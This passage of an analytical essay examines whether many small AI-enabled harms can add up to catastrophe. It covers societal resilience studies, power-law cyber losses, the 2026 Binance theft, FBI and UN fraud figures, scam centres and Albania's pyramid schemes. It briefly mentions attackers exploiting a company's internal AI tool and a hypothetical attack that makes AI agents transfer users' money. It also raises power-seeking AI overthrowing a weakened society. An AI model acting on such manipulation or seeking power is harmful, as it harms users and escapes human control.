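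Archaeology offers some evidence that repeated shocks can strengthen a society. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, examined 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated finds as a rough measure of population. Where downturns were more frequent, populations resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. But even the region with the highest rate had only 17 downturns in about 10,000 years, and the median downturn in the study lasted 98 years. A population may recover over a century while several generations live without working courts. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether an institution can adapt to a new kind of fraud every month.

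### Could anything prove the hypothesis wrong?

Unless somebody specifies the critical level of damage beforehand, no outcome counts against the hypothesis. If society survives, a defender can say that harms haven't yet reached that level.

Kasirzadeh also considers a related objection, that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is realistic and shows where monitoring is needed, and she calls for simulations and a search for early warning signs. That is a reasonable research programme, but the measurements don't exist yet. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual harms are easier to overlook than vivid disasters, so missing data is only weak evidence of safety.

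One promising warning sign is slower recovery from disruption. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for it in the south-western United States between about 500 and 1300. They used tree rings in old building timber to count how many trees people felled each year. A bad harvest may disrupt building for only a year if a society recovers quickly. The slower the recovery, the longer the disruption lasts and the more closely each year's count resembles the previous year's.

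This resemblance increased in the decades before four of five major transformations, in which people abandoned established ways of building and living. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce such a pattern about 0.4 percent of the time. Bad years for maize don't explain most of the transformations, since equally bad or worse years had passed earlier without ending an era. The exception was the last, when a severe drought struck and the remaining farmers left part of the region.

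These results support the idea that a society can become fragile before a shock arrives, and that the fragility can leave measurable traces. They don't show that an accumulation of small harms caused the fragility. Tree-felling is also an indirect measure of social stability. The researchers already knew when each era had ended, and spotting a collapse in advance would be harder.

A wider study of premodern states, *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the data covered 324 states. Tim Kohler, who worked on both studies, says that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. That fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but states could also grow weaker with age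 for reasons unrelated to repeated small harms.

Slower recovery suggests a way to test the hypothesis. If small harms are weakening a court, it should take longer to clear its backlog after each new surge in cases, even when the surges are the same size. If it keeps clearing the backlog just as quickly, the harms probably aren't weakening it.

### Is it really existential?

Rome's collapse wasn't existential, because humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is evidence that harm can spread around the world, but not that the world can't recover. Vaccines and expertise also spread through global connections.

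Bales has a better answer, because his routes to existential catastrophe don't depend on society collapsing beyond recovery. A society weakened by many crises might be unable to stop a small group from seizing lasting power, or might hand so many decisions to AI systems that people can't take control back. Such a society would also be easier for a power-seeking AI to overthrow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, similarly concerns people losing influence as AI takes over their roles. Bales concedes that these routes are speculative, and it is hard to see how ordinary fraud or forged documents would do much to bring any of them about.

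### If an institution stops doing its job

Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk. An even weaker version could define "collapse" as an institution no longer doing its job, for example a court that can no longer hear urgent cases within the legal time limit.

Nobody then has to defend the least supported parts of the hypothesis, that the damage is permanent and that it spreads across the world. The core mechanism is unchanged. Harms arrive faster than the institution recovers, and eventually it fails under a strain it could once have handled. That strain can now be small. If a court has spent two years falling behind because of forged evidence, a few weeks of flu among its staff might be enough to make it miss the limit.

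This version is also much easier to test, because researchers can compare courts that received many forgeries with courts that received few. They would have to separate the effect of AI from that of budget cuts, which also slow recovery. They could also check whether the failure spreads. If slow courts leave fraudsters unpunished, fraud may increase and send the courts more cases, which would be a small example of Kasirzadeh's reinforcing loops.

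With this change, the hypothesis no longer qualifies for the special priority that some people give to existential risks. A government can usually repair a failed court by hiring judges and clerks, so the case for acting early depends on how many people would suffer before the repair and how much cheaper prevention would be.

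## Records of cyber losses: whether the largest events dominate

Cyber losses happen every day, unlike the collapse of civilisation that Bostrom and Kasirzadeh each describe, which nobody has observed. Researchers have more than 20 years of records of data breaches, thefts and extortion, some of which state the loss in money. These records can help test the simplest claim about small harms, that their total is large compared with the damage from rare disasters.

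The records also cast doubt on the choice between many small harms and one large harm. Some losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. The same kind of attack may then cost most victims very little and a few victims billions.

### How fast large losses become rarer

Statisticians often describe large losses with a power law. If X is the size of a loss, then for large values of x:

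P(X > x) is proportional to x^−a

P(X > x) is the probability that a loss is bigger than x. The tail exponent, a, determines how fast this probability falls as x grows. When a is lower, the largest events make up more of the total loss. If a is 3, losses above $10 million are 1,000 times rarer than losses above $1 million, because 10^3 is 1,000. If a is 0.7, they are only five times rarer.

The exponent a also determines whether the average loss is finite, which it is only when a is greater than 1. Losses of $10 million to $100 million are ten times as big as losses of $1 million to $10 million but 10^a times as rare, so they contribute 10^(1−a) times as much to the average. If a is 1.5, each tenfold step up in size contributes about a third as much as the step before, and the sum is finite. If a is 0.7, each step contributes twice as much as the last, and the sum grows without limit.

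Real losses can't be infinite, because the world has only so much to lose. But if the exponent is below 1, the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones. The average tends to jump with each new record loss, and more data won't stabilize it until losses reach their upper limit, whatever that is.

### The largest of a million losses

Suppose a million independent losses exactly follow a power law with a minimum of $1 (a Pareto distribution). The table gives the median for the largest loss, so the largest would exceed this figure half the time.

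| Tail exponent | Average loss | Typical largest loss | Largest loss compared with the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | $1.50 | $113 | About 0.01% of the total |
| 1.5 | $3 | $12,800 | About 0.4% of the total |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $630 million | The total averages 3.3 times the largest loss |

When the exponent a is greater than 1, the average loss is a/(a − 1) dollars, and the total is usually close to a million times that. For an exponent of 1.5, the total is about $3 million, and a typical largest loss of $12,800 is 0.4 percent of it. Occasionally the largest loss is much bigger, which raises its average share to about 0.9 percent.

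That method fails for an exponent of 0.7, because there is no finite average to multiply. But Bingham and Teugels proved in 1981 that if the exponent a is between 0 and 1, the ratio of the total to the largest loss averages 1/(1 − a) once there are many losses. In *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, Nguyen (2018) restates this result and proves that the largest loss makes up a larger share of the total when the exponent is lower.

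A short calculation confirms the formula. Among many losses, the expected number of other losses larger than a fraction t of the largest is t^−a − 1. If a is 0.7, for example, an average of about four other losses are at least a tenth as large as the largest. Integrating t^−a − 1 from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the expected sum of all the other losses as a multiple of the largest, which is a/(1 − a), or about 2.3 in this example. Adding the largest loss itself brings the expected total to about 3.3 times the largest loss.

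The formula doesn't include the number of losses, so a billion small thefts would not reduce the largest loss's share of the total any more than a million would. But if the average loss is finite, that share shrinks towards zero as losses accumulate.

Even then, one event can cause an unusually bad year. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) proves a version of this for exponents below 2. If a country's losses had an exponent of 1.5, small losses might make up nearly all the damage for many years, and then a single attack might cause a terrible year.

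### What the records contain

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 data breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. It measured losses in stolen identities, such as credit card and social security numbers, rather than money. For breaches of more than about 70,000 identities, the tail exponent was 0.7, give or take 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities, about as many as the next three combined.

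The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportions of large and small breaches stayed much the same. They were also similar across businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent of 0.7, twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many identities, because more breaches mean more chances of an enormous one.

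A stolen card number doesn't necessarily cost anyone money, so records of financial losses are more useful here. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses a commercial database of 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 had a recorded loss above zero. Of those, 85 percent cost less than $2 million, and 0.17 percent, about eight events, cost more than $1 billion.

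The median loss was $108,000, but the mean was $16.8 million. More than nine in ten events cost less than the mean, since the 90th percentile was $6.4 million. The largest 0.5 percent of losses, about 23 events, added up to roughly as much as all the others combined. Not all of these losses came from misuse, because the database also includes software errors, accidental disclosures, and companies that collected people's data without permission.

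Both studies treat each breach or loss as a separate event. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) instead looked at events that hit several organisations at once. They call events that cost at least $1 billion "cyber cats" and smaller ones "cyber kittens". Only 24 cats are known from the past 30 years, too few to estimate their power-law exponent reliably, so the researchers tested whether kittens and cats follow the same power law.

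The researchers had an AI model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and pick out those with a shared cause. It found more than 150 smaller events, called "kittens", alongside four known catastrophes, or "cats", including the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. Because insurance payments don't show the full economic loss, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year.

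A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit to these numbers. (The paper's figure of 1.74 is the exponent of the probability density, which is always higher by one.) An event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The researchers extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, costing about $200 billion by their estimate, would happen once every 206 years on average.

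That figure is very uncertain. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation of the results was 621 years. They also assumed that ten times as many victims means ten times the loss. Two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data about as well. People's responses may also limit the largest events. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it could reach them.

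### Missing losses and disputed exponents

All these records miss many small losses. Maillart and Sornette found fewer small breaches than their power law predicted, and concluded that the database was incomplete. They estimated that attackers were constantly targeting the home computers of about 50 million Americans, but the database included hardly any of these cases. If one person had lost their identity in each case, the missing cases would have added more than half as many stolen identities to the database as the TJX breach did.

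Shevchenko and colleagues note that companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. A small company can probably do this more easily than a large one that has lost a billion dollars, so the records may overstate the share of large losses. As a rough check, if each of the 127,459 events without a recorded loss cost the median of $108,000, together they would add $14 billion to the recorded total of about $79 billion. The 23 largest events would still make up more than 40 percent of the damage. This estimate leaves out events that never entered the database.

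Estimates of the exponent also vary, even from the same database. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) got estimates below 0.5 for most types of event and industry, which would make the tail even heavier than Maillart and Sornette found. The standard method uses only the largest losses. If researchers include too few, chance has a big effect on the estimate. With 25 losses, for example, an estimate of 1 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true average could easily be finite or infinite. If they include too many, some of the losses may be too small to follow the power law.

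Some of the largest recorded losses may also be wrong. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, point out that companies may never pay some of the huge sums reported after an attack. They therefore left out some of the biggest losses and found that the estimated exponent changed a great deal depending on how many they removed and which method they used. As a result, the calculated price of insurance ranged from affordable to prohibitive.

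The largest events therefore probably make up much of the recorded damage to organisations, but it is unclear whether the exponent is 0.5, 0.7 or 1.1. Most of the data also predate mass access to capable AI. If AI makes small attacks much easier but large ones only slightly easier, the largest events' share of the damage could change.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

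The Binance theft shows how much one event can outweigh many others. In Shevchenko and colleagues' data, half of the losses were $108,000 or less, and another 35 percent were below $2 million. Together, those nearly 4,000 events over 13 years cost at most about $3.5 billion. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao's estimate of how often cryptocurrency hacks occur. At that rate, a year's hacks would have to average about $5 million each to equal the theft.

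AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes Binance's account of a months-long operation that began in June (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The hackers compromised two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. They were still stealing nearly four hours after the first theft. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the hackers used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

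People disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. Zhao said afterwards that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal, interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the only new element was the victim's AI tool, which the hackers could exploit. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

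These views are compatible, because AI can make hacking easier in general without having been decisive here. Fake job interviews worked before chatbots existed. Zhao also has a reason to emphasise AI, since the alternative explanation is that the company he co-founded had weak security. The attack was by a state-backed group that prepared for months, so it provides little evidence about what amateurs can do when everyone has access to AI.

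Binance survived the theft. It covered the losses with its own funds, and Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that it had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets within a week. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt after losing a tenth as much.

### When the victim's wealth limits the loss

A fraudster can't steal billions from someone who has $20,000 in savings, even if the victim borrows money to pay. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches at organisations grew with the number of employees, so the size of the victim seems to limit how much an attacker can take there too.

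A limit like this greatly reduces the largest loss's share of the total. Suppose fraud losses start at $100 and follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7, as low as the one for data breaches, but nobody can lose more than $1 million. The average loss is then about $5,000, and a million frauds cost about $5 billion. The largest single fraud accounts for at most 0.02 percent of that. Rich victims would still matter a great deal, because about 1,600 people would lose the full million and together account for nearly a third of the damage.

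Total losses then grow mainly with the number of frauds. Twice as many frauds of this kind would cost about twice as much, and the yearly total would be fairly predictable. The FBI's national fraud totals and the UN's regional estimates consist largely of losses like these, so the reasons to take those figures seriously don't depend on the exponent for attacks on large companies.

But one cause can still harm a great many people at the same time, as when attackers exploited MOVEit. These are called correlated losses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 percent of deployments of advanced AI depend on three providers. If a criminal found a way to make one provider's AI agents transfer money from their users' accounts, each user might lose only $500, but with 20 million victims the attack would be a single $10 billion event.

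### A steady loss against a rare catastrophe

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs the world $100 billion every year. An attack that would do $10 trillion of damage has the same expected annual loss if its chance of happening is 1 percent a year, and a greater one if the chance is higher. For an attack that would cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance is 10 percent a year.

Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event at least as large as MOVEit, which they assume cost $2 billion, occurs about every four years. If the power law continues up to $10 trillion and no event can cost more, such events would cost an average of about $15 billion a year, well below $100 billion. But the average would be about $67 billion with an exponent of 0.5 and less than $5 billion with an exponent of 1. Most of the expected loss comes from events larger than any in the claims data, and the estimate doesn't cover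 engineered pandemics. As with Bostrom's catastrophes, even decades without a $10 trillion attack would be only weak evidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1 percent.

Expected loss doesn't account for how people react. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance collapsed, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Fraud that costs $100 billion over a year is less likely to cause such a shock, though it may make people reluctant to shop or bank online.

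Reserves also limit which losses can be compensated. A fund that collected $110 billion a year could pay for $100 billion of fraud a year indefinitely, but if it saved all its income for 20 years, it would have only $2.2 trillion to pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Expected loss also doesn't distinguish damage that people can repair from damage they can't, or include harms without an agreed price, such as a court that stops hearing cases.

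Even if two dangers have the same expected loss, a government may be able to reduce one more cheaply than the other. Suppose it can spend $1 billion a year either to prevent 2 percent of the frauds or to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. Preventing the frauds would save $2 billion a year, while lowering the chance of catastrophe would save an average of $5 billion a year. If the same money could prevent 10 percent of the frauds, it would save $10 billion a year, and preventing fraud would be the better choice.

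## Online fraud and the scam industry of Southeast Asia

The last comparison assumed that fraud costs the world $100 billion a year. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scams cost about that much in 2025 in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand alone. Criminal groups commit much of this fraud through scam centres, where workers, many of them held by force, defraud strangers online. The victims live all over the world, but the centres are concentrated in a few countries, notably Cambodia and Myanmar. Fraud could therefore affect the governments of those countries very differently from governments elsewhere.

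### When a fraud attempt pays

On average, a fraudster makes money if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost of the attempt. If s is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost, an attempt pays when:

s × G > c

If a fraudster keeps $2,000 from each successful scam after paying the money launderers, and each attempt costs $1, more than 1 in 2,000 attempts must succeed for the fraud to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to 1 cent, the required rate falls to 1 in 200,000.

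The lower cost matters most for scams that used to be unprofitable. If one in 100,000 people on a list of 10 million would believe a particular story, contacting the whole list produces 100 victims and $200,000. At $1 an attempt, this would cost $10 million and lose money. At 1 cent, it would cost $100,000 and make a profit of $100,000. The other 9,999,900 people lose no money, but they have one more reason to distrust real messages from their bank.

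Bulk email cost almost nothing long before AI, so AI makes a bigger difference to frauds that need a long conversation. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains that a trained person used to have to talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a criminal network could target at once. If that conversation costs $200 in labour and a successful fraud brings in $2,000, the network breaks even if one target in ten pays. If software can do most of the talking for $2, it breaks even if one in 1,000 pays.

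AI may not do much to reduce fraudsters' costs beyond the cost of talking to victims. They still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money, and they need more of them as the number of victims grows. Scam centres that use forced labour also spend less on workers than ordinary call centres do, so AI saves them less.

Banks can also make the scheme unprofitable by stopping payments. If they stopped three-quarters of the payments in the example of 10 million people, the fraudster would collect $50,000 after spending $100,000.

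### Translation, imitation and conversation

Criminals use AI translation to target people in many languages at once, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). But Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*, describes job advertisements linked to the industry that sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. This recruitment suggests that software can't handle the whole conversation.

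AI can also imitate a particular person. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that criminals can convincingly copy someone's voice from ten seconds of audio, and that online black markets sell kits with artificial faces and voices. A caller can then pretend to be the victim's daughter or the head of the victim's company. Investment scammers may use a fake video of a celebrity to promote a worthless scheme. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds that they use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target.

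INTERPOL, the international police organisation, says that AI agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* says only that agents may allow large-scale crime to continue without human oversight. It is unclear how often criminals use agents this way. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, finds no systematic evidence on how widely criminals have adopted AI tools or how much the tools help them, and warns that striking individual cases are shaping policy.

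The nearest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on scam revenue comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. It compared scam operations that had paid known sellers of AI tools with the rest. Those with AI links took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, Investment Executive reports. INTERPOL cites this result as evidence that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable, but the figures are for revenue, not profit. AI may also not be the cause of the difference, because large, well-run operations may be more likely to buy AI tools.

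In the same comparison, the operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89, according to The Next Web. That is nine times as many transfers for 4.5 times the money. If both groups operated for equally long, the average transfer to the operations with AI links was about half as large. This roughly fits the inequality, since cheaper attempts make smaller gains worth pursuing.

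### How much American fraud involves AI

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Fraud accounted for about 85 percent of the losses. Of the complaints, 22,364 referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the total. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. "Distress" scams, which include calls from the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

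The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages that persuaded them to send money. The FBI points out that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI doesn't prove it, since the numbers would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Even where scammers did use AI, some victims would have paid without it.

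AI also can't explain most of the long rise in fraud. Reported losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Losses then took three more years to double again. More than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which criminals would find useful even without AI.

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints only in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Suppose none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI. AI would then account for about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in losses since 2024. If victims also failed to recognise AI in a further set of losses four times as large, it could account for roughly the whole increase, so the data cannot establish how much of the increase is due to AI.

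Many victims never report fraud. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148 billion in 2025, more than seven times the reported amount, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. AI-enabled fraud therefore still makes up about 4 percent of losses, and the larger estimate does not help determine how many victims failed to notice AI.

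### Regional and global totals

UNODC estimates that online scams in the Asia-Pacific region caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. Press accounts don't explain how the agency calculated this range, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that losses had at least tripled since 2023. Some of this apparent growth comes from the addition of Australia and New Zealand, since UNODC's earlier estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion (2024) covered only victims in East and Southeast Asia.

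The newer range also doesn't measure the income of Southeast Asia's scam centres, because it leaves out what they steal from Americans and Europeans and includes frauds by other criminals. For the centres' income, Lucente cites UN human rights office estimates that scam operations take in about $64 billion a year worldwide, including more than $43.8 billion in the Mekong region.

INTERPOL's assessment puts worldwide fraud losses at $442 billion in 2025. The figure comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud organisation, rather than from police records. INTERPOL rates the global risk from financial fraud as high and expects it to escalate significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming more available and fraud is easy to get into. It also reports that fraud-related alerts between police forces rose by 54 percent from 2024 to 2025, though this may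 partly reflect greater police effort rather than more crime.

| Amount | What it measures | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $20.9 billion | Losses that victims reported in the United States, 2025 | FBI complaints |
| $148 billion | All American losses, reported or not, 2025 | Consumer Federation of America |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | Losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | UNODC |
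| $442 billion | Losses worldwide, 2025 | Global Anti-Scam Alliance |
| $64 billion a year | Revenue of scam operations worldwide | Estimates cited by the UN human rights office |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Even the smallest is more than three times the Binance theft.

### Where the victims live

Reported losses average about $140 per American household, while the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of losses works out to $1,009 per household. Most households lose nothing, but 12,444 people aged 60 or over reported losing more than $100,000 each, which a retired person may never earn back. INTERPOL describes lasting trauma among victims and, in the worst cases, suicide.

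A government can absorb these losses much more easily. Even $148 billion is roughly half a percent of the United States' yearly output. INTERPOL's member countries, when surveyed, expected fraud to do major harm to the economy, society and security, but only moderate harm to governance.

Overload is a more realistic worry for the police. Fraud makes up 43 percent of estimated crime in the United Kingdom, according to INTERPOL. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about 2,350 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. In 2025 it received almost 3,000 a day. These counts don't show how many complaints investigators follow up or how long victims wait. Many victims are also too ashamed to come forward, which reduces the workload of the police but not the harm.

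Some countries have reduced their losses. INTERPOL reports that Singapore lost about $721 million to scams and cybercrime in 2025, less than in 2024. Since December 2024, Singaporean banks and phone companies that neglect specified duties, such as sending alerts about risky transactions, have had to compensate victims of certain phishing scams. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to block transfers by a customer they believe is being defrauded, even if the customer insists on paying. In the inequality, both rules lower the fraudster's chance of success.

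The timing is consistent with the rules having caused the fall, but doesn't prove it. The second of them applied for only half the year, and in a country of six million people a few very large frauds can change the total. Losses also started from a high level, and even after the fall Singapore lost about twice as much per person as Americans reported to the FBI. In July 2026, Tabla reported losses of about S$275 million (US$213 million) so far that year. Unless that count was several months old, losses were still falling.

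The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Losses to these scams still rose by 25 percent in 2025, to $7.2 billion. Singapore's experience is evidence that a well-organised state can reduce fraud while capable AI is widely available, but not all rich countries have done so.

### Where the scammers work

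Lucente cites estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the scam industry of the Mekong region. Many answered fake job advertisements and were then held captive in compounds, where guards punish those who refuse to defraud people. By late 2025, INTERPOL had recorded trafficking victims of nearly 80 nationalities in scam centres worldwide. A worker who sends a thousand dishonest messages a day may therefore also be a victim, acting under threat of violence, and none of the loss figures include the harm to that worker.

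The industry can be very large relative to the local economy. In 2023, UNODC estimated that scams in one country, which it didn't name, generated between $7.5 billion and $12.5 billion a year, or up to half of that country's GDP (Scoop, *ASEAN, China, And UNODC Agree To A Plan Of Action*). The owners can move most of this money abroad, so the estimate doesn't mean that half the economy depended on fraud. But even if only a tenth stayed in the country as rent, wages and bribes, that would be worth up to 5 percent of GDP.

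Many people who never defraud anyone, including landlords, builders and casino owners, have a reason to keep scam centres open. UNODC's 2026 report, quoted in The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*, describes an "ecosystem of ancillary services", many of which look like ordinary businesses. A government that shuts down the scam industry also takes income away from these people, not just from criminals.

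Some of the money also buys protection. UNODC found in 2023 that certain crime bosses had allied with influential officials and business leaders, and that some presented themselves as philanthropists. In eastern Myanmar, armed groups control the land on which some compounds stand, so police can't simply raid those compounds. The US Treasury sanctioned one of these groups, the Karen National Army, in May 2025, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators and providing security for their compounds.

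Small thefts can have this effect because the money collects in one place. If a million victims lose $2,000 each in a year, the total is $2 billion. That loss is barely noticeable when it is spread over several rich countries. But if the criminals who receive the money spend 1 percent of it on bribes, they can pay $10,000 each to 2,000 officials, which could be every important official in a poor border province.

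### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

Cambodia's border clashes with Thailand in 2025 drew international attention to the scam centres, and the government responded with raids, a new law and efforts to build an international coalition, according to Quitzon's *Cambodia's Scam Center Cleanup* (2026). Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives the official results from July 2025 to October 2026. The authorities also charged and detained 5,032 suspects, revoked 18 casino licences and froze more than $300 million in bank accounts.

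The frozen bank balances equal less than 1 percent of a year's scam revenue in the Mekong region, although the authorities also seized other assets. A high number of raids does not necessarily mean that the industry is shrinking. If the owners of one compound move their workers into 20 villas, the police can raid 20 sites instead of one.

Seong Jae Shin, an analyst at UNODC, told reporters in July 2026 that the big centres "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." According to Fortune, he said scammers had moved into villas and other properties, where the Cambodian authorities find them much harder to catch. A Cambodian official said in September that the country had eradicated its large compounds, but CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) reports that the government hadn't published a full list of the sites it had raided.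 Shin's claim and the official's can both be true, because the large compounds may be gone while the business continues elsewhere.

Some of the scam industry has left the country. In a 2025 statement, published by Scoop as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, UNODC said Asian crime syndicates were expanding into remote areas and other regions, partly to guard against further raids. INTERPOL has since received reports of new centres in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America. Lucente calls the main pattern displacement and warns that operations are settling in places with weaker governments.

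By late August 2026, Cambodia had arrested nearly 30,000 suspects, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations* (2026). Only 15 of them, about one in 2,000, were senior officials or law enforcement officers. In October, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported hardly any arrests of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the industry. Cambodia raided 972 sites, so it can clearly still act, but it may have trouble acting against people with influence, a problem that more police officers wouldn't fix.

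### Did fraud weaken these governments?

The fraud totals clearly support the claim that many small harms can add up to a very large loss. The evidence that fraud overloads institutions is much weaker, because it consists mostly of complaint counts.

It is harder to judge whether fraud has weakened the countries that host scam centres, because weak government helped attract the centres. Lucente describes corruption and poor financial oversight as conditions that let scam economies develop. UNODC wrote in a report quoted by Fortune (2024) that scam hubs were "adding to existing governance challenges" in border areas. Myanmar has been in civil war since the army seized power in 2021, and its government would have little control over parts of the border even without the scam centres.

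Weak policing probably attracts scammers, who then bribe officials and weaken policing further. This would be one of Kasirzadeh's reinforcing loops. Researchers could gauge its strength by checking whether bribery grew faster in border districts where scam centres opened than in similar districts without them. Faster growth would show damage to local government, but not that a later shock, such as a banking crisis, would hit those districts harder.

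The scam industry doesn't need AI to operate on a large scale. By 2023, when it relied mainly on human workers, its income in one country had already reached the equivalent of half that country's GDP. Better AI might weaken the industry's influence over its host countries, because a group that can defraud people in 20 languages with a few staff and rented software needs less land, fewer guards and perhaps fewer allies in government. Fewer people might then end up in forced labour, but the group would be harder to find and its victims abroad could lose more.

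## Fraud that brought down a government: Albania in 1997

Albania offers clearer evidence than Southeast Asia, where it is hard to tell whether fraud weakened governments or weak governments attracted fraud. In the winter of 1996–97, companies that had taken deposits from roughly half of Albania's population stopped paying their depositors. Within about four months the government had fallen and most of the army and police had deserted. The fullest account is *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis 2000), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study first published as a working paper in 1999.

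### How the schemes worked

When communism ended in 1991, Albania was the poorest and most isolated country in Europe. Three state banks held more than 90 percent of deposits, and a payment between them could take over 15 days. People distrusted the banks and kept much of their money in cash. Informal companies borrowed from households and lent to small businesses, which both the government and the IMF considered useful. Other companies took deposits in the same way but invested the money themselves, or claimed to. Until the end of 1995 they paid 4 to 5 percent interest a month.

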